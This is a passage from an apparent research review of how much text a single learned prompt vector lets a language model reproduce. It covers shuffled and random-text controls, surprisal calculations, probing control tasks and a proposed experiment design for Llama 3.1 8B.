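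No two rows share the same model, entry point, control text and metric, so we can't simply rank the results. Vector size doesn't explain the differences. Four of the studies used vectors of 4,096 numbers, and one such vector carried roughly 360 bits of random text in the LSTM study, 980 in the study by Chen and colleagues (who did not look for the limit), 1,916 in the ReFT test with LLaMA-1 7B and 4,541 in the study by Kuratov and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B. These capacities span a thirteenfold range, so a capacity measured in one set-up is a poor guide to the capacity of another.

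The evidence is weakest for shuffled text, because only two of the nine studies include it and both give the scores only in charts.

### What each control takes away

| Control | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | Vocabulary, topic, word frequency, spelling | Word order, and with it grammar and set phrases |
| Random words | Spelling | Also topic and normal word frequency |
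| Uniform random tokens | Nothing but the list of possible tokens | Also whole words; rare tokens become as likely as common ones |

Each control removes everything that the one above it removes, plus something else. Comparing ordinary prose with random tokens therefore measures all of these losses together, while comparing neighbouring rows is more specific. The step from shuffled words to random words still removes both topic and word frequency, since a random list is as likely to contain "turmeric" as "the". Drawing random words as often as they occur in ordinary writing separates the two, because this frequency-matched text has no topic but keeps the usual number of commas and "the"s.

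We can put a ceiling on what order is worth. Twenty different tokens can stand in 20! orders, and picking one of them takes up to

log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits.

Repeated tokens lower this a little, because swapping one "the" for another doesn't change the text. If "the" occurs three times, the number of distinct orders falls by a factor of 3! = 6, which saves 2.6 bits.

GPT-2's total surprisal is about 80 bits for twenty tokens of prose, on the figures used earlier, and at least 312 bits for twenty uniform random tokens. In principle, someone could encode the shuffled prose in 80 + 61 = 141 bits, using 80 for the original and 61 for the rearrangement. GPT-2 can't do this, because it has to predict the shuffled tokens in their shuffled order. If it predicts each token only from how common it is, at around 10 bits per token, its surprisal for the shuffled text is about 200 bits. Surprisal alone therefore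 predicts the ranking that Subramani and colleagues found with GPT-2, with books easiest, gibberish hardest and shuffled text about halfway between.

Encoding the order of the tokens also takes more bits per token as the text gets longer, up to 3 for 20 different tokens and up to 5.6 for 128. Natural text tends to need fewer bits per token as it gets longer, since more context makes the next word easier to guess. A gap between a text and its shuffled version therefore means little unless the researchers report the text's length.

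### The LSTM's 25-token limit, in bits

In the LSTM, recovery of random tokens dropped quickly beyond 25. Subramani and colleagues used a vocabulary of 20,234 tokens, so 25 uniform draws cost at least

25 × log₂ 20,234 ≈ 25 × 14.3 ≈ 358 bits.

On news that it had not trained on, their largest model had a perplexity of 48.9, which is 5.6 bits per token. The same number of bits therefore covers

358 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 64 tokens of news.

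Few news sentences are that long. A more typical one of 30 tokens has a total surprisal of about 168 bits, the same as 12 random tokens, and the LSTM recovered many of the short random sequences well. The news sentences therefore rarely reached the total surprisal at which the LSTM failed to recover random sequences, so the difference in surprisal could explain the whole gap.

Only sentences well over 64 tokens could show that news had a further advantage. Subramani and colleagues report that the largest model still scored at least 0.8 on long sentences, but they don't give the lengths, so we can't tell whether it did.

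Whether this makes the gap an artefact depends on the question. If we want to know whether the language model contributes anything, we should compare texts of equal length, because the model's contribution is the lower surprisal of news, and matching the texts in bits would hide that difference. But comparing texts of equal length is misleading if we want to know whether a vector stores less when its target is random, or whether random text causes some extra difficulty. Those questions need texts of equal surprisal.

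### Other things that can produce a gap

**Rare tokens.** Uniform sampling is as likely to pick a token the model has hardly ever seen as it is to pick "the". It may be hard to make the model produce such a rare token by gradient descent, however much capacity the vector has. If just 1% of the vocabulary were impossible to produce, about 72% of random 128-token sequences would contain at least one such token and so could not be reproduced exactly. Researchers can check for this problem by sorting errors by token frequency, or avoid most of it by using frequency-matched text.

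**The unit of shuffling.** Shuffling tokens breaks up longer words as well as sentences, so "ing" may appear with no verb before it. A low score then reflects lost spelling as well as lost order. Shuffling whole words keeps the spelling, so comparing the two versions would show how much spelling matters. A third option is to shuffle within blocks of five or ten words, which destroys only the local grammar and keeps the passage's overall order.

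**Scores at the top or bottom of the scale.** GPT-2 scored 100 BLEU on the book sentences, so its vectors might have had room for much longer ones. The ICAE scored only 0.2 BLEU on random text, yet thousands of bits probably got through. Lengthening every kind of text in small steps until recovery fails would avoid both problems. Kuratov and colleagues used larger steps for books, going from 1,568 tokens straight to 2,048, so the true limit for Llama 3.1 8B could lie anywhere between the two. That would make it 2.0 to 2.6 times the model's limit for random words.

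**Failed searches.** The most dramatic example is in the LSTM study, where Subramani and colleagues reached a best BLEU score of 99.8 with conjugate gradient descent but no more than 1 with Adam, a more common optimiser, using the same models and vector sizes. Anyone who had tried only Adam would have concluded that an LSTM can't recover sentences. Subramani and colleagues took the difference as a sign of how irregular the search problem is. The learning rate may be a simpler reason, because they set it to 0.0001, a hundredth of what Kuratov and colleagues later used with a similar optimiser.

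Results can also differ between runs with the same reported settings. For Llama 3.1 8B at a learning rate of 0.1, Tarasov and colleagues report an average of 1,438 tokens in their main results and 1,064 in an appendix. For Pythia 1.4B at a rate of 0.5, they report 430 and 544. Some of the appendix results use 10 passages instead of 50, but the Pythia results vary so little between passages that this alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A 25% gap between natural and random text would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference if the two came from separate batches of runs.

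It is fairer to run all the texts together, try the same learning rates and starting points on each, and keep the best result for each. If Chen and colleagues had tried each string only once, they would have counted some of their random strings as impossible.

One can also measure how often the search fails by repeating it from new starting points on a random sequence for which gradient descent has already found a vector. A solution exists, so any failure must come from the search.

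Prefix match counts only the tokens before the first error, so a small difference in accuracy can become a large difference in score, especially in long texts. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, its average prefix match is 56% on a text of 128 tokens but only 5% on one of 2,048. Greedy decoding has a similar problem, so its score should appear next to the bits gained and the accuracy under teacher forcing.

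Chen and colleagues tried five random strings at each length. That is enough to show that working prompts exist, but it is weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because a method that works only 55% of the time would still succeed on all five strings about one time in twenty.

Samples of 50 texts also leave some doubt. Llama 3.1 8B gained 325 more bits on books than on random words, which Kuratov and colleagues treat as no difference. If the spreads they print are standard deviations over 50 texts of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 132 bits, so the difference is probably real, though small. Shuffled text has an advantage over random text here because each passage can be compared directly with its own shuffled version, which removes the variation between easy and difficult passages.

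### Changing the model instead of the text

Another control keeps the text and removes what the model has learned. Zhong and colleagues used it when they trained prompts to extract facts from BERT. On a reduced version of their test set, the prompts reached 50.8% accuracy with the real BERT and 19.9% with a copy that had random weights.

Most of the 19.9% came from always giving the most common answer in the training examples. For example, Antarctica was the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents. For a few kinds of question, the prompts learned subtler patterns. On questions about which languages people spoke, they got 25.3% right with the random network, and only 7.3 percentage points of that came from giving the most common answer.

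A failure on the random network is harder to interpret. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for prompts made of ordinary tokens, scored 0% there, even though it had learned from the training examples. With the real BERT, it found prompts for six kinds of fact that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. The prompts needed a working model to produce those answers. Zhong and colleagues therefore warn that tests on a random network may underestimate how much a prompt can learn.

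Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 doesn't measure BERT's knowledge either, because BERT may also know some of the facts that the random network got by guessing. Zhong and colleagues separated out 10,546 "easy" facts, which a word-counting classifier or a retrained BERT with random weights or random embeddings could predict. On the remaining 23,493 "hard" facts, their prompts scored 33.0% and handwritten prompts scored 24.3%. This is better evidence that training the prompts brought out knowledge in the model, although they note that some of the hard facts might be predictable too.

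In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which keep the model and replace the labels. A part-of-speech probe normally learns to assign one of 45 tags to each word in a sentence. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

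| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real tags barely changed (97.2%), but selectivity rose to 16.6. The same approach would suit learned prompts. If a much smaller vector still recovers prose but no longer recovers random text of the same length, the model must be supplying much of the prose.

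They also compared a trained language model with an untrained network. The linear probe scored 96.6% on the trained model's second layer and 96.3% on the untrained network. Those scores alone would have wrongly suggested that training added almost nothing. But selectivity, which takes the random labels into account, was 31.4 for the trained layer and only 20.6 for the untrained network, because the probe on the untrained network had relied more on memorising individual words.

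*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, so the control changes the kind of task as well as removing the linguistics. The same objection applies to random text, which differs from prose in much the same way.

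*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe based on learned prompts, which scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, though it was the most selective by the researchers' other tests. They traced the contradiction to the mistaken assumption that a model's representations can't help with random labels. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart also makes it easy to learn an arbitrary tag for each.

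The same is true of gibberish. The model's predictions are useless on such text, but training on ordinary text may still have made the model better at reading details out of a vector.

The 2019 LSTM study contains evidence for this. Subramani and colleagues trained each model twice, once on 10 million sentences and once on 50 million. For the smallest model, the extra data reduced perplexity from 125.2 to 79.2, or from 6.97 to 6.31 bits per token. The same number of bits could therefore encode sentences about 10% longer. Yet the share of sentences recovered exactly from a vector of 8,192 numbers rose from 38.5% to 73.0%. Such a small reduction in bits per token could hardly nearly double the number of sentences recovered, so the extra training probably also made the model better at using the vector, or made good vectors easier to find.

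Researchers still use these controls. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns a random part of speech to each distinct word, as Hewitt and Liang did. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to describe the labels instead of measuring accuracy, which requires more tuning of the probe. Tarasov and colleagues recently ran a control on the model itself, in which a network with random layers reproduced 148 tokens of prose.

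*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides the most careful recent example. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the success labels only among states from the same position, so the control probes could exploit only position. All 50 real probes beat their controls on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The average margin was about 0.28 with a Llama model and 0.26 with a Qwen model.

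Text controls could apply this idea by scrambling only the property being tested and keeping everything else that might affect the score, rather than replacing the passage with noise.

### A design that separates the explanations

Suppose we want to know how Llama 3.1 8B reproduces a page of fiction from one learned prompt vector. We would start with 50 stories published after the model's training data ended. For each story, we would make a version with its words shuffled and a frequency-matched random text using words from other stories.

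The story and its shuffled version should have the same number of words. The story and the random text should have the same total surprisal, so the random text will usually be much shorter. At the rates measured earlier, 3,000 bits would cover about 980 tokens of a book but only about 410 tokens of random words. The vector can hold around 4,500 bits, so testing six sizes from 1,000 to 6,000 bits would cover texts that are nearly always recoverable, texts that almost never are, and the range between.

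Part of the surprisal of random text arises only because the model predicts sentences. To correct for this, we would measure surprisal with the general vector suggested earlier, trained on many other random texts, already in place. The stories should have a general vector of the same kind.

Each search would use several starting points and the same set of learning rates. It would continue until the correct token scored clearly higher than any other at every step, so that rounding errors couldn't change the output of greedy decoding. We would repeat the searches on a copy of the model with random weights.

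The last part is a transfer test. For each story, someone writes a paraphrase, and we measure how much the story's vector lowers the paraphrase's surprisal. Some of the benefit will come from names and other shared words, so the control is the vector for the shuffled story, which had to produce exactly the same words.

| Comparison | Result | Explanation it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New story, greedy decoding | The model reproduces it exactly | The model recalled the passage from pretraining, or relied on being given the correct preceding tokens |
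| Story and its shuffled version, equal length | The model recovers more of the story | The vector stores every token, and the model's predictions play no part |
| Frequency-matched random text | The model reproduces it exactly | A vector can only cue text that the model could already produce |
| Story and random text, equal surprisal | The model recovers both equally often | Natural text has a large advantage beyond being easier to predict |
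| Story, model with random weights | The model reproduces part of it | A model must know the language to read text out of a vector |
| Paraphrase, with the story's vector and with the shuffled story's vector | The story's vector helps more | The vector encodes only which words occur, or only one exact sequence |

The opposite results would usually be less conclusive. If the model with random weights reproduced nothing, for instance, the search might have failed, as it did for AutoPrompt. If the story's vector did not help with the paraphrase, the vector might still depend heavily on the model's predictions for the original wording.

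The experiment is feasible, at up to about 2,400 processor-hours. Fifty stories, three kinds of text, six sizes and four starting points make 3,600 searches each for the trained model and the random copy. Kuratov and colleagues needed at most about 20 minutes per search on one high-end processor, so each model would take up to about 1,200 hours. Tarasov and colleagues used about 2,800 hours for their whole project.
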